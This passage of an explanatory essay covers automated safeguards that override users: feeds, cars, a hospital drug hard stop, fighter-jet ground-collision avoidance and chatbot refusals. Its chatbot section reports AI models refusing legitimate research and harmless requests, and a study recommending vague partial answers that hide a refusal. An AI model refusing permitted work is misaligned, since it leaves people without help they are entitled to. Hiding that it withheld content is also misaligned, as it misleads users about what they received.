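Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked 24 people to stop a moving circle near a goal by pressing a key to brake it. In 90 of every 105 trials, the key did not control the brake, and the circle stopped by itself at a random point near the goal. Participants knew that the computer often controlled the circle, but not in which trials. In half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed white when they pressed the key.

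Participants rated their control over the stop, on a scale from 0 to 10, at 6.08 with the flash and 5.82 without it. In a second experiment, 24 new people rated it at 5.51 and 5.07. The flash raised the rating only when it followed the key press and came from the circle. Flashes at random moments lowered the rating from 5.91 to 5.54, and a white square that appeared just above the circle made no significant difference. In a third experiment, participants controlled every stop and knew it, and the flash had no effect.

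The flash added less than half a point to the rating. More surprisingly, people without the flash still gave 5.82 to a key that did nothing, compared with 6.80 in the trials where the key worked. Pressing a brake and then watching the circle slow down near the goal was apparently enough to produce most of the feeling of control.

Nakashima and Kumada also report that the flash helped most for people whose sense of control had dropped most under automation (correlation 0.43). This is weak evidence because they calculated both the improvement and the drop by subtracting the same no-flash rating, so random errors in that rating would produce a positive correlation even if the two were unrelated.

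### Settings that do nothing

Researchers call a control a *placebo* if it appears to work but doesn't perform its stated function. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) ran an interview study and an online study with an experimental social media feed. Viewers were more satisfied when the feed came with control settings, whether the settings worked or not. One placebo was a slider that appeared to set how popular the posts should be but only shuffled them. It raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

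That result has not held up well. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute with a working setting, a placebo setting or no setting. The largest estimated difference in satisfaction between any two versions was about 0.13 points on the same scale. Fewer than a third of the people who had a slider used it. Using the placebo raised the estimated chance of feeling in control only from 8 to 12 percent.

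Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original slider may have been useful after all. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones, whereas in the newer feed people could keep scrolling.

Choosing gives people less of a false sense of control than psychologists once thought. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants on choices between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances.

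The false feeling of control therefore seems to depend on people acting, getting the result they wanted and being unable to tell what caused it. A guardrail that silently corrects slips meets these conditions much better than a settings menu does.

### Whether felt control is enough

A designer might conclude that a protection only has to preserve the feeling of control. On this view, users would lose only the ability to crash. They would be safer because the machine catches their mistakes, and content because they feel in control. They would also leave the protection on, unlike the drivers who disconnected their ignition interlocks.

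Good evidence supports the claim about *safety* while the help is working, but users may come to overrate their own skill. In the 2021 braking study, drivers rated their own driving higher when the car was secretly helping. People who overrate their skill may follow more closely or drive faster. They may also do badly when the help is absent, as the hints of over-reliance in the racing study suggest. Help that users know about can encourage risk too, but those users can be more careful when it is off.

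*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The computers on an Airbus normally override any action that would stall the plane, but this protection stopped working when ice blocked the speed sensors. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. An alarm had alerted the pilots to the change, so the loss of protection was not hidden from them. But the two younger pilots had done most of their flying in Airbus aircraft, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying by hand.

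The evidence that users would be content with a control they do not have comes from sessions lasting minutes, and Hsu and colleagues' results suggest that the effect can be tiny. The effect may also end when users find out that they lack the control. Hsu and colleagues give the example of Facebook's "Friends Only" setting, which still let apps used by a person's friends receive that person's data. A lawsuit and a five-billion-dollar settlement followed.

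More fundamentally, none of these experiments stopped people from doing something they wanted to do. A parent rushing an injured child to hospital would notice a speed limiter at once, and a flashing light on the pedal would not make them feel in control. Felt control can replace actual control only when the protection does not conflict with what the user wants, which is also when the user loses least by lacking actual control.

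These experiments did not test whether people keep the protection switched on. The ignition interlock shows that people disable protections they resent, but not that they keep those that leave them feeling in control. A hidden protection may stay on only because its owner doesn't know about it. An owner who believes they always brake in time also has little reason to repair a faulty sensor or pay for automatic braking in their next car.

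A better argument for preserving the feeling of control is that it may well keep people alert. In their 2019 review of driving automation, Wen and colleagues warn that drivers who lose the sense of agency may disengage from driving and rely too much on the system. They mention reports of Tesla drivers falling asleep with Autopilot on. Nakashima and Kumada likewise hope that a stronger sense of agency would keep operators ready to take over, but warn that a false one could make them careless. To take over successfully, however, people also need to know which of their actions have an effect, and a false feeling of control misleads them about this.

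### Consent and blame

When a program overrides a command, even a user who is safe and content has consented to something other than what happens. A student who pressed the right arrow key was asking for a right turn, and the program didn't make it. But people also seem able to consent to a rule in advance. Someone who buys a car knowing that it brakes in emergencies has agreed to the braking, even if the car doesn't signal it each time. That kind of consent doesn't cover a protection the buyer has never heard of.

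Users may also get the blame for outcomes they could hardly affect. Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for a failure, which protects the machine's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and they had to judge it by a tank that stayed full. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

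In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Video showed the driver looking down before the crash. But federal investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's original automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

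The operator does not always get the blame. Elish notes that the press blamed the computer for the Therac-25 overdoses, partly because investigators had traced the fault before the public heard about the overdoses. She is writing about public opinion, not legal liability.

A false sense of control could lead users to blame themselves for a system's faults. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people often took responsibility when their feed surprised them, even if the settings worked at random. Users who think a fault is their own mistake are unlikely to report it, so the manufacturer may take longer to find it.

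### The case for benevolent deception

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) argue in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* that designers have concentrated on eliminating malicious deception and overlooked the useful kind. They define benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer.

Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes telephone switching equipment in the 1960s that put callers through to a wrong number when it failed to connect a call properly. Callers assumed they had misdialled and tried again. This spared them some confusion, but it also protected the phone company's reputation.

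The first condition is therefore that the deception must not serve the owner at the user's expense. The office thermostat described by Smithsonian Magazine, which controls nothing and keeps tenants from phoning the landlord, looks doubtful by this standard. Hsu and colleagues also consider whether little is at stake, as with a lift's fake "close door" button, and whether users would endorse the deception if they knew about it. They cite a 2013 survey in which about 21 percent of people rejected placebo treatment in all cases and 76 percent accepted it if the doctor was certain it would help, but designers rarely have that certainty.

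One of Hsu and colleagues' possible exceptions is a guardrail. A person with an eating disorder keeps asking a platform for more dieting videos, and the platform quietly ignores the requests. The person might later endorse this for the sake of their health. But the platform has to infer the illness from searches, and a dietitian who makes the same searches would never learn why the requests don't work. A visible limit would let the dietitian object, but it would also be easier for someone who is ill to get around.

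For most guardrails, the question is whether the benefit depends on keeping users unaware of them. Automatic braking stops a car just as quickly if the driver knows about it. Knowing about the help doesn't necessarily destroy the sense of agency either. Nakashima and Kumada cite an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which computer assistance increased people's sense of agency even when they knew about it. Drivers would have good reason to endorse automatic braking, but not telling them about it needs a separate justification.

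### One emergency stop in two cars

Suppose two identical cars are travelling at 60 km/h when another car cuts in front of each. Both start braking after 0.1 seconds, and their drivers reach the pedal after 0.7 seconds, roughly as in the 2021 braking study. One car displays nothing, while the other shows a small sign on the dashboard just after the danger has passed whenever it brakes before the driver.

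| | Silent car | Car with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| **What the driver knows** | They braked, and the car slowed in time | The car braked first, and how often this happens |
| **What the driver probably feels** | In control, and pleased with their reactions | Slightly less in control, and perhaps annoyed |
| **What the driver can correct** | Very little, because they don't know there was a problem | Their following distance, the system's settings or a faulty sensor |

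The feelings in the table are predictions, because none of these studies compared the two designs. In a real car, the driver might feel the early braking even without a sign. The sign might also reduce the driver's sense of control more than predicted, since participants in Le and colleagues' study felt less in control when a partner could step in.

At 60 km/h, a car covers 10 metres in the 0.6 seconds between the automatic braking and the driver's own. If the car doesn't show a sign when it brakes, the driver may learn to follow at a distance that is safe only because of those 10 metres. In a rental car without the system, the same reactions could end in a crash. A driver who has seen the sign many times has a reason to leave a bigger gap, though some drivers will just rely on the car.

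A sign that the car has intervened matters most when the system makes a mistake. Suppose the car brakes hard for a plastic bag and the car behind runs into it. To everyone else, it looks as if the driver braked for no reason, and the driver may think so too if their foot reached the pedal a moment later. If the car shows that it braked first, the driver knows what happened and can ask for the car's data. The driver of a silent car may never think to ask, even if the car stored the same data.

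## Controlled trials of software that refuses a request

A doctor whose prescription is blocked knows it at once, while a driver may not notice when a car brakes by itself. Software blocks are also easier to test on real users than brakes are, because the same program can block one person's request and allow another's. Researchers can therefore randomly assign people doing their ordinary work to either version.

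Brian Strom and colleagues ran such a trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals in 2006 and published it in 2010. They wanted to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, but some need both. According to a Penn Medicine press release, about 300 patients a year receive the combination there, and it can be justified for some, such as HIV patients.

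### The hospital trial

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups, and analysed 1,971. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reports that in the control group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was the hospital's usual practice. In the other group, a window appeared and the computer blocked the order.

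This was a near-hard stop because clinicians could override it, though Penn Medicine calls the override "deliberately inconvenient". Clinicians had to phone the pharmacy unless they entered that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, which they did for only seven alerts.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the same drug within ten minutes. For the control group, they used the moments when the alert would have appeared.

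| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians analysed | 985 | 986 |
| Patients whose orders triggered alerts | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The stop roughly halved the share of alerts followed by a reorder of the drug, from 86.5 to 42.8 percent. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the stop were 88 percent less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The effect was large, but it was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined.

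The ten-minute limit probably makes the stop look more effective than it was, since a pharmacist may take longer than that to call. The measure also counts every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug.

The stop delayed or prevented treatment that four patients needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The university's ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months. The board had hesitated to approve the trial because it thought the stop was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group might be unethical.

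### Why the override failed

Strom explains in International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* that the clinicians probably got distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacist. KFF Health News' *Computer-Assisted Decisions Can Sometimes Cause Problems For Prescribing* summarises a newspaper report that the ways to get around the stop were too cumbersome or slow.

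The clinicians could override the stop by making a call, but if a busy clinician forgot, the patient did not get the drug. In usual practice, the patient got the drug unless someone intervened, and the pharmacist was responsible for calling. A stop that automatically prompted the pharmacist to phone the clinician might have kept most of the protection without relying on the clinician's memory, but the trial did not test one.

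The wording of the alert may also have contributed. It told clinicians ordering the antibiotic to contact the pharmacy if the need was urgent. It told those ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic only to discontinue the antibiotic, and did not say what to do if the patient needed both drugs. Two of the four delays involved warfarin. So did 78 of the 83 reorders in the group with the stop, according to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*.

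### Whether the stop hurt anyone

According to Penn Medicine's release, none of the four patients "were harmed". Strom, however, told the Wall Street Journal's health blog that putting the stop in place "actually hurt people" (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*), and told HealthExec that it "later caused harm".

Strom and Schinnar's own account supports the release on this narrow point, since the researchers reviewed the four patients' records and found no infection or clotting problem that the delays could have caused. Strom may have been counting the missed treatment itself as the harm. The stop still exposed all four patients to a serious risk.

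The board knew about these four delays, but nobody had counted the bleeds that the stop prevented. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is therefore unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The researchers also looked only for delays that the stop had probably or definitely caused, so there is no comparable figure for the control group.

### How many harmful orders a stop must prevent

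Suppose a stop prevents N harmful orders and delays D needed ones. If a harmful order does an average amount of harm b, and a delay does an average amount d, the stop does more good than harm when

N × b > D × d, or N > D × (d/b).

The trial gives rough values for N and D. The groups differed by 43.7 percentage points. If this difference applied equally to all 52 patients, about 23 avoided the combination because of the stop. Four of those 23 were presumably the patients whose treatment was delayed, which leaves 19 harmful orders prevented, or nearly five for each delay. The stop was therefore worth having if a delay did less than about five times as much harm as the dangerous combination.

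In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital judged that going without the antibiotic was riskier for these patients than taking both drugs. If so, d is larger than b, but it would have to be about five times as large to settle the question. The table shows how much the answer depends on this ratio. For illustration, it assumes that the combination causes two extra serious bleeds per 100 patients and that a serious bleed is as bad as a serious result of a delay.

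| Serious harms per 100 delays | Harmful orders the stop must prevent per delay | Needed to outweigh four delays | Were 19 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 10 | Yes |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | Just short |
| 20 | 10 | 40 | No |

The estimate also rests on only four delays among 52 patients. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 18 percent, so the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 13 down to less than 2. On these figures, the board's decision was defensible, but finishing the last month would have been defensible too.

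The calculation also shows the value of a good override. If a better override had reduced the delays from four to one without letting additional harmful orders through, a delay would have had to be 19 times as harmful as the combination for the stop to do more harm than good.

When nobody has a good reason to take the blocked action, D is close to zero and a hard limit is easy to justify. Strom gives the example of prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Another example is running a microwave oven with its door open, which the door interlock prevents. The two hospitals went back to having pharmacists call about warfarin and the antibiotic.

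### Softer alerts and other hard stops

The same group tested a milder design in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), which looked at the dangerous combination of warfarin and anti-inflammatory drugs. Half of the 1,963 clinicians got an alert that they had to respond to before continuing, while the others got the software's standard alert, which required no response. Requiring a response had no detectable effect. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 25 percent of the alerts that required a response and 28 percent of the standard ones.

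The trials differed in the drugs and in what the control group received, as well as in how strict the alert was, so they do not show that only a hard stop works. Clinicians may have had better reasons to prescribe the anti-inflammatory drugs, or may have considered that combination less dangerous.

The few direct comparisons of hard and soft stops favour hard stops. Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 studies in 2018, counting a stop as hard if the user could not proceed at all or needed someone else to override it. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that most of the studies found improvements in care. Four compared hard and soft stops; three favoured the hard stop and one found no difference. None of the four compared rates of patient harm, which the Pennsylvania ethics board most needed to know.

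Ten of the studies looked at whether users accepted the stops, and three of these found poor acceptance. In one, clinicians avoided a template for chemotherapy notes because it contained hard stops. In another, clinicians seem to have entered false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. In a third, many took the quickest route through a compulsory pain assessment even when it produced contradictory records. Entering false data may be worse than cutting the wire on a seat-belt interlock, because the next doctor may rely on it. Acceptance was better where staff had helped to design the stops, and one study attributed its good acceptance to how rarely the stops appeared.

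*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a more recent systematic review, found that randomised trials supported only alerts that interrupt the user, and that most studies described their alerts too briefly to show which design features mattered. It cites an earlier finding that clinicians override 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Prompts that ask people to approve an AI agent's actions could easily train them to click through in the same way.

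### How people judge a chatbot's refusal

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way a chatbot refuses a request makes a difference to the user. Users who are refused usually have no person to appeal to, but they can reword the request, try another chatbot or give up.

In one trial, researchers recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight exchanges, or 3,840 in total. Each exchange began with an innocent-sounding question and a motive for the participant to imagine. The motive for requesting classic jokes, for example, might be to put them in a coffee-table book or to adapt them into jokes that offend particular groups. The participant then read an answer that the researchers had generated in advance. Four of the eight answers were complete, and each of the other four refused in a different way. The chatbot refused the harmful requests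 for some participants and the harmless ones for others.

The table shows how much each kind of refusal changed the average rating compared with a full answer, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 |
| Refusal with reasons | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 |
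| Partial answer | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 |

The study had no question about control, but its question on frustration mentioned feeling blocked from a goal. Explaining a refusal lowered frustration a little, and giving a partial answer lowered it much more. The motive made almost no difference to most ratings.

Zheng and colleagues recommend the partial answer as the best way to refuse. They defined it as a deliberately vague answer that does not say the chatbot is holding anything back, so it hides the intervention, as the silent car did. They call this an illusion of compliance, yet participants rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons. Participants were only imagining that they needed the information. Someone who really wanted to know how to recover a relative's deleted photos would soon discover that the answer was useless, perhaps after wasting an afternoon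 on it.

A later experiment gives another reason not to design refusals for satisfaction alone. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with a chatbot's answers, some correct and some false. In most groups, the chatbot declined to answer two or four of the questions. These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

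When a chatbot refused two questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant. Explanations seem to lose their effect with repetition, much as hospital alerts do. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users either escalating or leaving when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word.

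### Giving the safe part of an answer

In 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains its models to refuse. Its earlier models learned to judge from the request whether the user meant harm, and then to comply fully or refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how easily this went wrong. Asked in two ways for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material, the company's o3 model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one.

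The newer method evaluates the answer instead of the user. During training, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because it helps so little. A fully safe overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to help as much as it safely can. Suggesting a safe alternative also counts as help.

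GPT-5, trained this way, said it would not give the details requested in the neutral fireworks question and explained why. It then listed the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of specifications to request from the manufacturer. Unlike the partial answers in Zheng and colleagues' study, this answer shows the user what the model will not provide.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 answered safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points for requests with both harmless and harmful uses and by 10 points for malicious ones. Human reviewers also judged pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour.

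| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Same model, trained to give the safe part | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The comparison within one model is more informative than the one between GPT-5 and o3, because GPT-5 was also more capable. It suggests that the new training made answers more helpful without making them less safe. The automatic helpfulness scores are less convincing. They rose most on malicious requests, but the scoring guide always gave a bare refusal the lowest mark, so almost any added advice would have raised the score. The human reviewers also hadn't asked the questions themselves, and a checklist may look more helpful to a reviewer than to someone who wanted a number.

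Other developers and researchers have also worked on adding explanations and safer alternatives to refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this growing body of work and proposes a method that keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Better-worded refusals don't help much if the chatbot should have answered in full. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models rarely refuse harmless requests on the older tests of this problem. They still make this mistake on harder tests. On one set of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2 percent, and a separate filter run by the provider blocked another 17.4 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the refusals therefore came from the filter, and training the model to give better partial answers would not change those.

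Specialists can face much higher refusal rates. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design in May 2026. All the requests were worded as legitimate research, and they came in sets of three that differed mainly in the protein: one from the human body, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent. When a model is running a long series of research steps, a single refusal can end the whole job.

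Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest gap between its refusal rates for the riskiest and the harmless requests, at 79 percentage points, but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. The gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was 65 percent smaller than for earlier versions because it refused more harmless research requests and was no better at catching the riskiest ones. Three other models refused too little, turning down only about 1 percent of a separate set of plainly harmful requests.

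What error rate is acceptable depends on how rare dangerous requests are. If one request in 1,000 on some topic is dangerous, and a filter refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests and 10 percent of harmless ones, it will block about 111 harmless requests for every dangerous one. By the rule used for the hospital stop, the filter is worth having only if one dangerous answer does more harm than 111 wrongful refusals. That is easily true of help with making a pandemic virus but hardly ever of an offensive joke. A strict filter is easier to justify if the software gives a partial answer and states what it left out, because most of the 111 harmless requests then still get a usable response.

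## Field records from aircraft, cars and factories

Fighter pilots tolerate false alarms even less than doctors or chatbot users do, because they often fly close to the ground on purpose. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is US Air Force software that takes control of a fighter about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, so it has a long record outside the laboratory.

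The system is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be staring at a target, disoriented, or unconscious after a hard turn drained blood from the brain. The blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, and recovery takes another 15, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain.

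Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The jet then rolled upright and climbed. The instructor learned only from the cockpit recording that the software had started the recovery.

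### Why warnings were not enough

The F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS. Amy Burns, who managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite them. The systems often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) adds that a warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and that a conscious one may misread it or make the wrong manoeuvre.

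Warnings worked better in aviation as a whole. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues credit them with significantly reducing crashes into terrain before reaching diminishing returns. Fighters are a harder case because they manoeuvre sharply at low altitude.

Engineers began developing Auto GCAS in 1984, and some of the thirty-year delay had little to do with technology. In 2003, Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot, reviewed the data behind an earlier decision to halt the program. The data did not include flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from them. Attitudes also contributed to the delay. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some decision makers believed good pilots don't crash and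 so don't need such a system. Its supporters therefore presented it as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety.

### Three principles, in order

The designers ranked their requirements:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or create a new danger.
2. *Do not impede.* It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation.
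3. *Avoid collision.* It must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

Ranking collision avoidance last among the design principles for Auto GCAS makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and it can't save anyone while it is off. A design that prevented every crash in testing but spoiled one attack run in ten might save fewer pilots in service than a less protective design that pilots left on. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the crashes in the historical record, which left some room to satisfy the first two principles.

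### The nuisance budget

Earlier systems based their warnings on height above the ground, which is a poor guide to danger. A jet flying at 600 mph loses about 760 feet each second in a 60-degree dive, but only about 77 in a 5-degree dive. A warning threshold high enough to help in the steep dive would trigger far too early in the shallow one.

The Auto GCAS team therefore measured time in 1997 tests run jointly with Sweden. Test pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated how anxious they had felt as they pulled up, which showed whether they had done so sooner or later than they intended.

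The tests showed that pilots would accept a recovery only if it used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and started no earlier than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which such a recovery would still clear the ground. The calculation of that moment already accounts for what each aircraft can do, so the same 1.5 seconds applies to all of them.

Lyons and colleagues call this interval the *nuisance budget*. The engineers could use it to cover uncertainty about the terrain map, the aircraft's position and the path of the recovery. If a coarse map had required a two-second safety buffer, the system would have pulled up half a second earlier than pilots would tolerate. Better maps and sensors let a system wait longer before intervening without becoming less safe.

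The timeline below is an illustration for a jet diving at 600 mph. Zero is the last moment when a full recovery would just clear the ground.

| Seconds left | Distance covered before zero | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,520 feet | The pilot is lining up on a target, and an automatic pull-up would ruin the attack |
| 1.5 | 1,320 feet | An alert pilot would pull up about now, and the nuisance budget begins |
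| 0.8 to 0.25 | 700 to 220 feet | Auto GCAS takes over |
| 0 | 0 feet | The budget runs out, and a later recovery would hit the ground |

Burns said the team designed the system to take over with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, but Koltai and colleagues write that it acts at 1.5 seconds. Both can be true if 1.5 seconds is the earliest the system is allowed to act and it usually waits longer. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that it never acted sooner than they would have.

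In control theory terms, Auto GCAS is close to a last-resort filter, the type that drivers in the racing simulator liked least. Pilots probably prefer it because it seldom interrupts anything they are trying to do. The racing filter intervened about a fifth of the time, while drivers were busy steering. Auto GCAS intervenes very rarely, typically when the pilot has passed out or doesn't know where the ground is. A gentler filter that started earlier would interfere with the controls during ordinary low flying.

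### The display and the override

Before the system acts, two arrowheads called chevrons move towards each other on the pilot's head-up display, a transparent screen in the line of sight. They meet as the takeover begins. The test pilots said the chevrons helped them anticipate the system, which is consistent with Shneiderman's advice to make automation visible.

But Lyons and colleagues warned that a pilot could also use the chevrons to judge how much closer to the ground they could fly. After a year of interviews with operational F-16 pilots, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) found in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* that the display could change how the pilots flew. Removing it would avoid that risk but make the takeover more of a surprise.

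At first, the test team let pilots override the recovery at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority, but the override later went through a major change. NASA's Mark Skoog, quoted in a list of aviation hazards kept by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, said testing showed that an override of just 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. Even a slight push in the wrong direction could take it through its minimum altitude, and a disoriented pilot is quite likely to push the wrong way.

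The revised design locks the pilot out of roll (tilting the aircraft sideways) and yaw (turning its nose left or right), but the pilot can still pull up harder than the computer does. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g instead of the automatic 5 and recovered roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. A pilot can cancel the whole recovery by pressing a paddle switch on the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

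The Auto GCAS override is much easier to use than the one in the Pennsylvania hospital trial, which depended on a busy clinician remembering to make a phone call. The pilot makes one movement with a hand already on the stick, and the force required makes an accidental override less likely. Auto GCAS also returns full control within seconds, unlike the permanent flight limits in some airliners.

### What the pilots said

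Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots, for 20 to 60 minutes each. The most important reason they gave for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests, the chevrons, and that it recovered the aircraft the way they had been trained to, with a roll to wings-level followed by a 5 g pull-up. That last reason is consistent with the robot-arm and driving studies, in which people minded help less when the machine did what they would have done.

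Sixty-five percent of the pilots chose level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale as the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with. At that level the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. So most of them accepted a very high level of automation for one narrow decision, even though their profession prizes personal control.

These pilots were not a neutral sample, though, because they had worked with the system for a median of 2.5 years and most strongly agreed that they trusted its engineers. Skoog, a co-author of the study, had worked on the tests. The interviews with operational pilots are better evidence of acceptance, and Ho and colleagues report that those pilots generally received the system well. The pilots often blamed its faults on hardware, which may have helped them keep trusting the software.

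### How many lives it has saved

Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS with AFRL and NASA, and its page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because it is older. In November 2025, The Aviationist was still citing a 2022 Air Force count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved.

On the F-22, the software enforces a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of following a map of the terrain. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves but Lockheed Martin counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered without further help. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot was disoriented and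 would probably have gone below the minimum altitude or hit the water otherwise. Including the F-16 pilots, the total is 14 to 16 saves.

Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. This is easy to judge when a student was unconscious in a steep dive, but much harder when a pilot responded to an alert. A fall in the crash rate would be stronger evidence. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at AFRL, says the system has "essentially solved" the problem of ground collisions for the Air Force F-16 versions that received it first.

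Shapiro reports that the Air Force used past accident rates to forecast that the system would save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. The count of lives saved passed 10 within about six years. The forecast may have been too low, or the count too high. Pilots may also have taken more risks because they had the system, in which case some of the saves were from dangers they would otherwise have avoided.

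None of these totals includes needless pull-ups or flights with the system off, so they don't allow the comparison of benefits and harms that the hospital trial did. Before the system entered service, the developers looked for problems on 103 test flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

The US Navy has since tested a similar system for its older F/A-18 Hornets. It takes over only if the pilot does not respond to warnings. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that 16 of the 64 test flights focused on false warnings and recoveries, and that installation across the fleet would begin in 2026. Aviation Week reports that the newer Super Hornets and Growlers are to receive Auto GCAS as well.

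### The seat-belt interlock as a contrast

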